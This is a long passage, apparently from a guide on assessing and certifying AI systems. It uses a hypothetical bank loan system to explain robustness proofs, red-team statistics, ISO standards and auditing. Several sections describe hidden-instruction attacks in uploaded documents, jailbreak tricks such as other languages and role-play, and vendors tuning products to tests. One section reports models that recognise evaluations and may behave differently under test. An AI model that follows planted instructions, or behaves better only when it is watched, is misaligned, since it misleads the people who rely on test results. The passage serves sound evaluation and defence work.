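Here R is the radius, the distance the guarantee covers. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, which measures its strength. p is the probability that the original network gives the majority answer on a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Half of a normal distribution lies below its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and an evenly split vote gives no guarantee.

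The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary between "forged" and "genuine". A theorem shows that no other shape of boundary is worse. If 99.3% of the noisy copies fall on the "forged" side of a flat boundary, the payslip itself must be about 2.46 standard deviations from that boundary. An applicant has to move the payslip that far before the vote is evenly split.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the company estimates it from a sample. Suppose the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies as forged, and the company accepts an error probability of 0.001. If p were below 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, the chance of 1,000 identical answers would be less than 0.001. The company can therefore use 0.993 as a lower limit for p. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23.

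More copies help surprisingly little. If 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would grow only to about 1.91. A few disagreements matter more, and the radius falls to about 0.99 if 990 of 1,000 copies agree. The error probability applies to each payslip separately, so among 1,000 payslips certified this way, one guarantee could well be wrong.

### What a radius of 1.23 means for an image

The distance in this formula is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one pixel of a greyscale scan from black to white is a distance of 1, which is within the radius, but turning two is a distance of 1.41, which is outside it.

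The radius covers many faint changes more easily than a few strong ones. An applicant could darken 100 single pixels by up to 31 of 255 levels each, and the detector would still give the same answer. If the applicant instead spread the change evenly over a million-pixel scan, the limit would be about a third of a level per pixel. The guarantee therefore covers the faint specks from the earlier example, but not the replacement of a 3 with an 8.

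The noise is much stronger than the changes the proof covers. With σ = 0.5, it typically shifts each pixel by about half the range from black to white. The company could get a larger radius by increasing σ, but the network would make more mistakes because the noise would hide more of the payslip.

The guarantee applies only to the majority vote. If the company proves its claim with 1,000 noisy copies but runs the original network once per document to save money, the bank's product has no guarantee. An assessor can easily check which method the product uses.

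### ISO/IEC 24029, part by part

The international standards for assessing the robustness of neural networks form a series, ISO/IEC 24029, which has two published parts and one draft.

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives a background overview of existing methods, and nobody can certify a product against it.

Part 2 covers formal methods. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), the user describes the network mathematically, states a requirement and then applies a method such as a solver to check it. The requirement can concern four properties:

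- Stability: the output stays the same when the input changes.
- Sensitivity: the output varies only within set limits.
- Relevance: the network relies on the right parts of the input, such as the wheels when it identifies a vehicle.
- Reachability: a system that acts repeatedly, such as an aircraft's collision avoidance, stays out of dangerous states.

A user who claims stability must at least define the input range, the output range and the property. To compare two networks, the user must check both on the same task, over the same range and for the same objective. These rules are sensible, but they let the user choose the range, so a company could follow them with changes of 2 brightness levels or of 0.002.

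Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires users to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it, but contains no general pass mark. Its clause on measuring adversarial robustness is only two sentences long, and the first attack it names is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a quick attack that testers should never use alone.

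ISO/IEC acknowledges that the draft's methods for estimating the probability of failure are "not sound", meaning they can miss failures. Suppose one in a million random changes fools the detector. A random sample would probably not include that change, but an attacker would look for it. Randomised smoothing also uses random samples, but a theorem covers the worst case. The draft does not mention smoothing, so a company that uses it would have to explain its method separately.

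Neither published part creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and a list by KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, marks both as not harmonised. They may still influence practice. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) searched 886 standards for an EU-funded project on AI in vehicles and drones and chose these two for detailed study.

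### The size of network that tools can verify

The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

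The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on seven of the sets.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
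| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the 18 problems in the last row let the attacker change only one pixel, and Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the changes. The row is therefore weak support for a seller's claim that verification now works for networks with 138 million parameters. No tool proved anything for the much smaller traffic sign networks. The difficulty depends on the network's size, design and training, and on the range of inputs.

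Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are particularly hard to verify. Those in the competition were tiny, yet the winner still failed on 77 of 200 problems in which each pixel could change by only 1 brightness level. The winning team had proposed these problems and left out the easiest ones, so the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but nobody knows the correct answers, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets.

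The overall figure of 94% is also higher than a laboratory should expect when it verifies an unfamiliar product. Participants voted on which problems belonged in the main track, and the winning team had proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 sets.

### The cost in accuracy

Developers usually have to train a network specially to make its robustness provable, and such networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that the developers of a leading training method trained with it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

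| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No result after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 levels | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 255 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 of 255 levels | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

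Networks without this training classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A developer who wanted a guarantee against barely visible changes of 8 levels would have to accept errors on more than 40% of the images, which is too many for a product such as a bank's forgery detector.

The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it may not be less robust. The verifier reached no result for 14.3% of its images, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%, while the standard network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. A buyer who compared only the certified figures could choose the less robust network.

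Attack tests give much higher figures. The top model on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021 classified 66.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when attacked with changes of up to 8 levels, nearly twice the certified accuracy in the table. Some of the difference may be due to weaknesses that no attack has found, but much of it is probably because developers have to give up accuracy to make a network easy to verify.

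### Real attacks may lie outside the distance

Besides making small changes in brightness, applicants replace digits, crop pages, and photograph payslips at an angle. A slight tilt that a person would hardly notice can change thousands of pixels by large amounts.

Developers can define other ranges, such as all rotations of an image within 5 degrees, but tools may only be able to handle very small ranges. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, the verifiers had to prove that a classifier for indoor objects gave the same answer when the camera moved slightly. α,β-CROWN succeeded in 93 of 100 cases, but typical movements were a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a loan applicant's hand moves.

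A stable answer can also be wrong, so a claim about stability is useful only together with accuracy.

### Most proofs hold only for the inputs checked

A proof about one payslip does not cover another. ISO/IEC calls this a local property and notes that such guarantees "do not extend to other samples". If the company proves its claim for 600 of 1,000 test payslips, and the sample is representative, the bank can estimate the share of future payslips for which a proof would succeed, but it can't tell which ones they will be.

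With smoothing, the company can calculate a radius for each document when it arrives. If an applicant has altered a payslip by less than that radius, the detector gives the same answer as it would for the unaltered version. The bank would have to pay for at least 1,000 runs of the network per document.

Global proofs, which cover all valid inputs, are more realistic when a network has only a few inputs and each has a clear meaning. The collision avoidance networks in the competition have five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state a rule for a whole range of flight conditions. By contrast, it is hard to describe "all valid payslips" as a range of pixel values.

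### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Verifiers generally reason about exact numbers, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because the intermediate result has too many digits to store, and 1 if it subtracts first. Two computers that do the operations in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network, which can change the answer when a score is near the boundary between "forged" and "genuine".

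Attackers can exploit rounding errors in a network's calculations. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had proved that no such images existed within the range. The proof was valid for exact arithmetic, but the network used rounded numbers.

The competition's organisers have faced the same problem. In earlier years they allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim and another refute it, with both answers counting as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to meet the limits exactly to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

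Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 of these answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Five tools gave none, including the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Before relying on a verifier, a laboratory could test it on the competition problems that have known answers.

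A bank can reduce these risks by asking for results from two independent verifiers and for a margin, so that a score barely above zero doesn't count as proof. It should also find out whether the company changed the network's arithmetic after the proof was done. Companies often store a network's numbers with fewer digits to make it run faster, and the proof then applies to a slightly different network from the one in use. The draft of Part 3 recommends checking robustness again after such a change.

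### Language models

No comparable guarantee exists for open-ended language tasks. A proof needs a defined range of inputs, which hidden instructions don't have. It also needs a definition of when an answer counts as unchanged, but two recommendations can differ in every word and mean the same thing.

The sentence classifier in the competition shows how researchers get around part of the problem. They took a sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, and generated variants with the same meaning. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then checked whether a small network classified every point in the box correctly, and confirmed this for 418 of 1,080 boxes.

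The 418 proofs apply only inside the box, and a new wording may fall outside it. They also don't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers. The 662 counterexamples are hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether the model's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same under tiny numerical changes. The method certified 40% of the samples for changes within a radius of 0.002. It relies on a safety factor, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 because the lower value had produced false guarantees. They found no more errors in 450 checks, but this is evidence from testing, not a proof. The result covers a single token from a small, old model, whereas the loan system's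 language model reads whole documents and writes a reasoned recommendation.

### Where proofs help an assessor

Proofs are most useful for small components whose inputs are numbers with a clear meaning, such as networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed these networks to the competition because aviation authorities expect strong evidence before they approve such products. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, which included rules such as "if the sensor readings are in this range, the prediction must be in that range".

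Similarly, if the loan company used a small network to score income, debts and repayment history, it could try to prove that a higher income never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. Bank staff can understand such a rule and judge whether it matters. A counterexample would also be useful, because the company could examine the exact case in which a higher income lowered the score.

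An assessor can combine proofs with attacks to test the forgery detector. Suppose a verifier proves that 600 of 1,000 forged payslips stay labelled as forged under the allowed changes, and the detector misses another 250, either unaltered or after an attack. Its robust accuracy on forgeries is then between 60% and 75%. The experts should spend their time on the 150 undecided payslips, since no allowed attack can succeed on the 600.

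The assessor's report should state the component and exact version that the verifier examined, the range of changes the proof covers, the share of payslips with a proof, and the accuracy on ordinary payslips. A proof about the forgery detector does not show whether an instruction hidden in a bank statement can change the recommendation, so the bank still needs attack tests for the language model.

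## Working out how much a passed test shows

If a laboratory tries 300 hidden instructions on the loan system and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. A system that followed one hidden instruction in 1,000 would pass the same test about three times out of four. An assessor can calculate how high the true rate could be, and use similar arithmetic to estimate how many weak products a whole scheme certifies.

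### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one gives no clue to the next. The chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The assessor finds the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

1. (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
2. 1 − p = 0.05^(1/300) = 0.990
3. p = 0.010, or about 1% per attempt

The 95% upper limit is 1%, which means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean. The probability that this product's rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor knew about the product beforehand.

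Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. To show a rate below 0.1%, the laboratory therefore needs about 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 attempts without a success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact numbers as 299 attempts for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, and also calculates how often a weak system would get a clean result by luck:

| True success rate | 250 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
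|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The second column matches AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. A list of that size is large enough to detect a weakness that shows up once in 100 attempts, but it would nearly always miss one that shows up once in 10,000.

The calculation is longer when some attacks succeed, but statistics programs include it as the Clopper-Pearson limit. In the earlier example, six of 400 bank statements changed the recommendation, and the system passed because that rate, 1.5%, was under the scheme's maximum of 2%. The 95% upper limit is about 2.9%, so the test did not show that the true rate was under 2%.

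To establish that, the laboratory could allow at most 3 successes in 400. But a good system with a true rate of 1% would then fail more than half the time. If the laboratory tested 2,000 documents instead, it could allow up to 29 successes, and the same system would pass about 98% of the time.

### What persistent attackers can do with a 1% chance

A 1% success rate per attempt is a small risk only if attackers give up quickly. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A clean result from 300 attempts doesn't rule out a risk that high. To keep the risk from 100 tries below 5%, the bank needs a rate per attempt below about 0.05%, and the laboratory needs more than 5,800 attempts without a success to show that the rate is that low. It may be cheaper for the bank to limit each applicant to five uploads, which would cut the 63% chance to about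 5%, as long as applicants can't open new accounts.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the same formula but warns that it may not describe adaptive attacks or cases of unequal difficulty. Suppose hidden instructions succeed 10% of the time in one loan file out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each file, attackers will have succeeded with only about 10% of the files, instead of 63%. The lower figure is reassuring only if attackers can't choose which file to submit, because a fraudster who can will look for the vulnerable ones.

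*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own chance of success and uses a few attempts at each to estimate the success rate for a much larger number of attempts. This saves a lot of testing, but the estimate depends heavily on requests that succeed very rarely, which a small test measures least accurately. A laboratory should choose the numbers of attempts before it starts testing, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends. Otherwise it could publish only the result for the number at which the product looked best.

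### Related attempts

Ten rewordings of one hidden instruction are weaker evidence than ten different ideas, because their results tend to be the same. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the size of each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation within groups, which is 0 for unrelated attempts and 1 if every attempt in a group has the same result. For 300 attempts in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5:

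1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.
2. The effective number of attempts is 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55.
3. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 55, or about 5.5%, instead of 1%.

Kaur warns that this is only a rule of thumb and prefers a beta-binomial model, which describes the groups directly. In this example, that model gives a limit of about 3.4%. If the correlation were 1, the laboratory would in effect have made only 30 attempts, and the limit would be 9.5%. A clean result gives no information about the correlation, because every attempt had the same outcome. The laboratory has to estimate it from another test or assume a cautious value, and should state in its report which it did.

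Even careful companies can leave it unclear whether they are counting prompts or responses. In its report on Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic counted four problem cases among 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can't work out the rate per response from these figures, even though responses are what users receive.

In an adaptive attack, each attempt builds on the last, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who makes 100 attempts on the loan system has run one trial, and an independent repeat needs a different expert who starts from nothing.

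One trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. Its failure to break the loan system is then nine times as likely if the system is strong as if it is weak. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean attempts to provide equally strong evidence that the success rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team also breaks 85% of strong systems, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely for a strong system, and the assessor learns little. A laboratory therefore needs to know how its testers perform against both weak and strong systems. Weak practice systems are easy to build, but it is hard to find one that everybody agrees is strong.

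### Attacks outside the sample

Every limit so far applies only to the kinds of attack the laboratory sampled. If all 300 bank statements hid the instruction in white text on a white background, the 1% limit covers only that trick, and a fraudster who hides the instruction in the file's title may succeed every time.

Suppose tests cover the methods behind 90% of real attacks and put an upper limit of 1% on their success rate, but nobody has tested the methods behind the other 10%. All the untested attacks might succeed, so the overall limit is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. Testing more white-text documents could reduce this only to 10%. Fraudsters can also switch to the untested methods, which would raise the overall rate further.

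Checking whether a test resembles real attacks is difficult. Kaur compared two well-known lists of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users and found the prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the messages. But most of those users were not attacking anything, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the lists resemble real attacks. A large public collection of real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of none. Banks' records of forged applications may be the best starting point for testing the loan system.

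### How many weak products a scheme certifies

A certification scheme is a test that sorts products into adequate and inadequate. Suppose 1,000 companies each submit a product, and 20% of the products are inadequate. The assessors reject 70% of the inadequate products and pass 95% of the adequate ones.

1. Of 200 inadequate products, the assessors catch 140 and certify 60.
2. Of 800 adequate products, they certify 760.
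3. Of the 820 certified products, 60 are inadequate, or about 7%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Inadequate share of certified products |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 7.3% |
| 10% of applicants are inadequate | 3.4% |
| 40% of applicants are inadequate | 17.4% |
| Assessors catch 90% of inadequate products | 2.6% |
| Assessors catch 50% of inadequate products | 11.6% |
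| Assessors pass 80% of adequate products | 8.6% |
| Assessors pass all adequate products | 7.0% |
| All applicants may try three times without changing the product | 14.1% |

How much a pass shows depends mostly on the quality of the applicants and the share of weak products the assessors catch. How often the assessors fail good products has little effect, although it matters a great deal to the companies that fail. A scheme can't fully control who applies, so its certificates may become weaker evidence if more of the applicants are careless, even if the assessors work as before.

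The last row assumes the assessments are independent. An inadequate product then has a 30% chance of passing each time and a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries. A company could exploit this by going to one laboratory after another until its product passes. Schemes can prevent this by keeping a shared record of failed assessments and requiring companies to repair the fault before they reapply.

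None of these inputs is easy to measure. Giving assessors practice systems with known weaknesses can show how many weak products they catch, as long as they can't tell the practice systems from real applications.

The same arithmetic applies when a program classifies attacks as successful or failed. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. Its simple scorers flag about 90% of real successes but also about 30% of harmless responses. If 10 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, such a scorer flags 9 of them and 297 of the failed attacks, so only 3% of the reported successes are real. A scorer that misses successes makes a weak product look safe. If it misses 30% of them, a clean result from 300 attempts puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%.

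### Agreement between laboratories

To measure agreement, a scheme has several laboratories test the same products without seeing one another's results. The simplest measure is the share of products on which they reach the same verdict, but this can overstate agreement when most products pass. Suppose two laboratories test the same 100 products. Both pass 80, both fail 6, and each fails 7 that the other passes. They agree on 86% of the products, but on only 6 of the 20 that at least one of them failed.

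1. They agree on 86 products, or 86%.
2. Each passes 87% of the products. If they gave their verdicts at random at that rate, they would agree 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, of the time.
3. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, is (0.86 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The failures show the problem more directly. At least one laboratory failed 20 of the products, but they agreed on only 6 of those.

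Some difference between laboratories' reported success rates is normal. If the true rate is 2% and each laboratory submits 400 different documents, their results will often differ by one percentage point and occasionally by two. Only a larger gap suggests that they are testing differently.

No published study seems to have had several laboratories independently attack the same AI product and compare their verdicts. The closest example concerns general ability. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one language model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits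 on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

The same model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States on a reading test. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States. The British and American scores differed by 9.4 points, although both teams reported margins of error of less than half a point. A small margin of error at one laboratory therefore did not show how close another laboratory's result would be. Security test results probably vary more, since they also depend on the attackers' skill.

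*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise, which included hidden instructions and tested two AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests, and participants from other countries judged the results in their own languages. The exercise could therefore measure how often human and AI judges disagreed, but not how much laboratories' results would differ if each ran its own attacks. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members of the network, including the EU's AI Office, ran cybersecurity evaluations of agents. The purpose was to improve testing methods, not to compare verdicts on products.

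A certification scheme could improve fairly cheaply by sending all its laboratories the same five products each year, some with planted weaknesses, and publishing the results.

### Tuning to the test

If a company trains the loan system on the 400 known bank statements, the system could get a perfect score on them and still follow the same instruction when it is written in Portuguese. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding harm in general, and notes that attackers have got past such refusals by using the past tense, other languages, codes and role-play.

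A company can also tune its product to a test without seeing any of the test documents. Suppose it has ten versions of the loan system, each with a true attack success rate of 2%, and tries each on 100 documents. Each version has a 13% chance of showing no successful attacks, but there is a 76% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the company reports only the best result, a buyer will think that version is much safer than the others. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the company tested and run a fresh test on the one it chose.

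The laboratory can detect tuning by writing new documents of the same kind after the company has handed over its final version. If none of the 400 old documents succeeds but 12 of the 400 new ones do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The laboratory should then base its verdict on the new documents. It can use them only once, because the company may train on them afterwards.

### Models that recognise a test

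A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. These runs were alignment tests, not security certification tests.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has published little on the size of the effect, or even its direction. In Anthropic's own audits of the model, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These signs don't show what the model would have done without that awareness.

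In the loan system, a model might detect that all the applicants have invented names or that the statements use the same template, and then examine the test files more carefully than a real customer's. The 1% limit from 300 clean attempts would then describe only how the model behaves in tests. More test documents wouldn't help, because the model could recognise those too.

The laboratory can check for this by submitting the same kinds of attack in two settings. It sends 400 documents in an obvious test and, with the bank's permission, mixes another 400 into ordinary applications, where a loan officer stops any payment on them. If 2 succeed in the first setting and 12 in the second, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The bank should then use the second success rate, 3%, to estimate its losses, whatever caused the difference.

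## Auditing the organisation and checking the auditor

A bank that buys the loan system rarely sees it tested against attacks, so it has to rely on an audit report. How far it can trust that report depends on what the company let the auditor see and whether the auditor would lose business by reporting a fault.

### From scope to sampling

An audit starts with the auditor and the company agreeing on its scope, meaning which products, versions and departments to examine. The auditor learns nothing about whatever they leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible system and readers take the result as a verdict on the whole company. Suppose the loan company sells its standard product to 20 banks and a faster version, without the filter for hidden text, to another bank. If the scope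 names only the standard product, an accurate audit could still mislead that bank.

The auditor then reads the company's policies, list of threats and test reports. These can show that nobody planned for hidden instructions, or that a test report covers a version the company never shipped, but not that staff follow the policies.

Interviews partly fill this gap. An auditor can ask two engineers separately when a failed test last delayed a release. If neither remembers a case, the organisation may not enforce its rule about failed tests. But employees may not know about a fault or may be afraid to mention it, so the auditor should choose whom to interview.

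Sampling shows how often staff follow a rule. Suppose the company's rules require a test for hidden instructions before each release, and it has shipped 150 releases. The auditor picks 20 at random and asks for the test records. If staff skipped the test for 15 of the 150, the sample will include none of them about 10% of the time. If the company picks the 20, the auditor may never find them.

### From tests to surveillance visits

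In the technical part of the audit, the auditor can run new attacks, repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether the results match, and check that the tested version is the one banks use. These checks give direct evidence about the product, limited by the sample and the testers' skill. They don't show whether the company would notice a new kind of attack next year, which is a good reason to examine the organisation as well.

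The auditor lists the requirements the company has not met, and the company gets time to meet them. Corrections can be superficial. If three releases have no test records, the company could run the missing tests and close the finding, but staff will go on skipping tests unless somebody finds out why they skipped them. A bank should therefore ask for the original findings as well as the final report.

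Someone who took no part in the audit should decide whether to grant the certificate, because an auditor who has spent weeks with a company may be reluctant to fail it. The decision-maker can spot weak reasoning but sees only the evidence the auditor collected.

Surveillance visits show whether the company has kept up its routines. A company that knows the date can prepare, and a yearly visit is too infrequent for a product that changes every week. Brundage and colleagues would match the checks to the pace of change:

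- Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as responsibilities and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.
- Software would monitor the system's behaviour and configuration continuously.

The certificate would lapse automatically after a material change to the AI system, but there is no agreement yet on which changes count as material.

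### The same faults under three kinds of access

The next table shows how likely an auditor is to find each of five hypothetical faults in the loan system. Each column adds to the access in the one before it.

| Fault | Documents | Queries to the system | Weights, logs and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has planned for hidden instructions | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| The filter misses instructions in Portuguese | Unlikely | Likely, if the testers try Portuguese | Likely, if the testers try Portuguese |
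| One bank's version runs without the filter | Unlikely | Unlikely, if the auditor gets the standard version | Likely |
| The company repeated a failed test until it passed | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely, if the logs are complete |
| Managers hide a second version from the auditor | Unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain |

Access to a model's weights, its internal parameters, lets auditors mount stronger attacks and examine the model with its safeguards removed. For several faults in the table, though, access to logs and staff matters more. This helps the bank, because the loan company can show its own logs and configuration records even if its model supplier keeps the weights private.

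Most outside assessments of leading AI models have had far less access. Brundage and colleagues report that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators could only query the models, as ordinary users do, and that companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back.

### Self-certifying an emotion recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) describes a case in which researchers assessed their own product, and testing revealed a weakness that the documents had not. The product was the software behind RIOT, an art installation that films visitors' faces and changes the course of a film according to their emotions. The researchers used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability,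 safety and security, and data protection.

The original software was no longer in development, so the researchers built a close copy that they could modify. It sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.9% of the time, about twice as often as chance. Tests then showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% it would have if it rated all four answers equally likely. This could not be seen from the earlier accuracy figures. The training images also had no labels for age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well across those groups.

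The researchers built a larger network, added a third collection of photographs and labelled the faces by demographic group. They also trained the model on altered images, for example with poor lighting or simulated head coverings.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
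| Accuracy by sex | No labels | 69.8% for women, 66.2% for men |
| Accuracy by race | No labels | From 62% to nearly 70% |
| Accuracy for people over 70 | No labels | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not reported | 54.9% |

The system passed on fairness and reliability, the two dimensions the researchers assessed. Its accuracy was above the 60% minimum. Accuracy improved by 14 percentage points, but the two figures come from different sets of images, so they aren't directly comparable. The model's confidence also rose, to about 79%. If that figure and the later accuracy figure of 68% describe the same images, the model is overconfident.

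The result for people over 70 shows the main weakness of self-assessment. The result is far below the 60% minimum, yet the researchers concluded that demographic gaps were acceptable. They explained that they had found no more photographs of older people, who are not the installation's main audience, and that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. This may be reasonable for an art installation, but an independent assessor might have insisted on limiting the certificate to younger visitors.

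Autischer and colleagues say the exercise did not establish conformity with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after sale and the formal assessment procedure. Self-assessment would not have been enough either, because emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses for which the Act requires a notified body when there are no harmonised standards.

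The exercise also provides little evidence about attacks. The altered images represented accidents such as blur and bad light, and the researchers left out the safety and security dimension for lack of time. They did show that a good questionnaire can lead developers to look for and fix faults, which is useful even if the resulting certificate has no legal effect.

### Competence and accreditation

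An auditor of the loan company needs several kinds of expertise. Accountants know how to sample records and trace who approved a decision, but may never have written a hidden instruction. A security tester may defeat the filter in an hour but miss that nobody at the company is responsible for fixing it. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists if the lead takes responsibility for the whole audit.

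In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint AI certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which owns the AIUC-1 standard. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Before relying on such a certificate, a bank should ask who carries out the test attacks and which similar systems those people have broken.

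Accreditation can confirm an auditor's competence, but it does not remove a financial reason to overlook faults.

### When the customer pays the auditor

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

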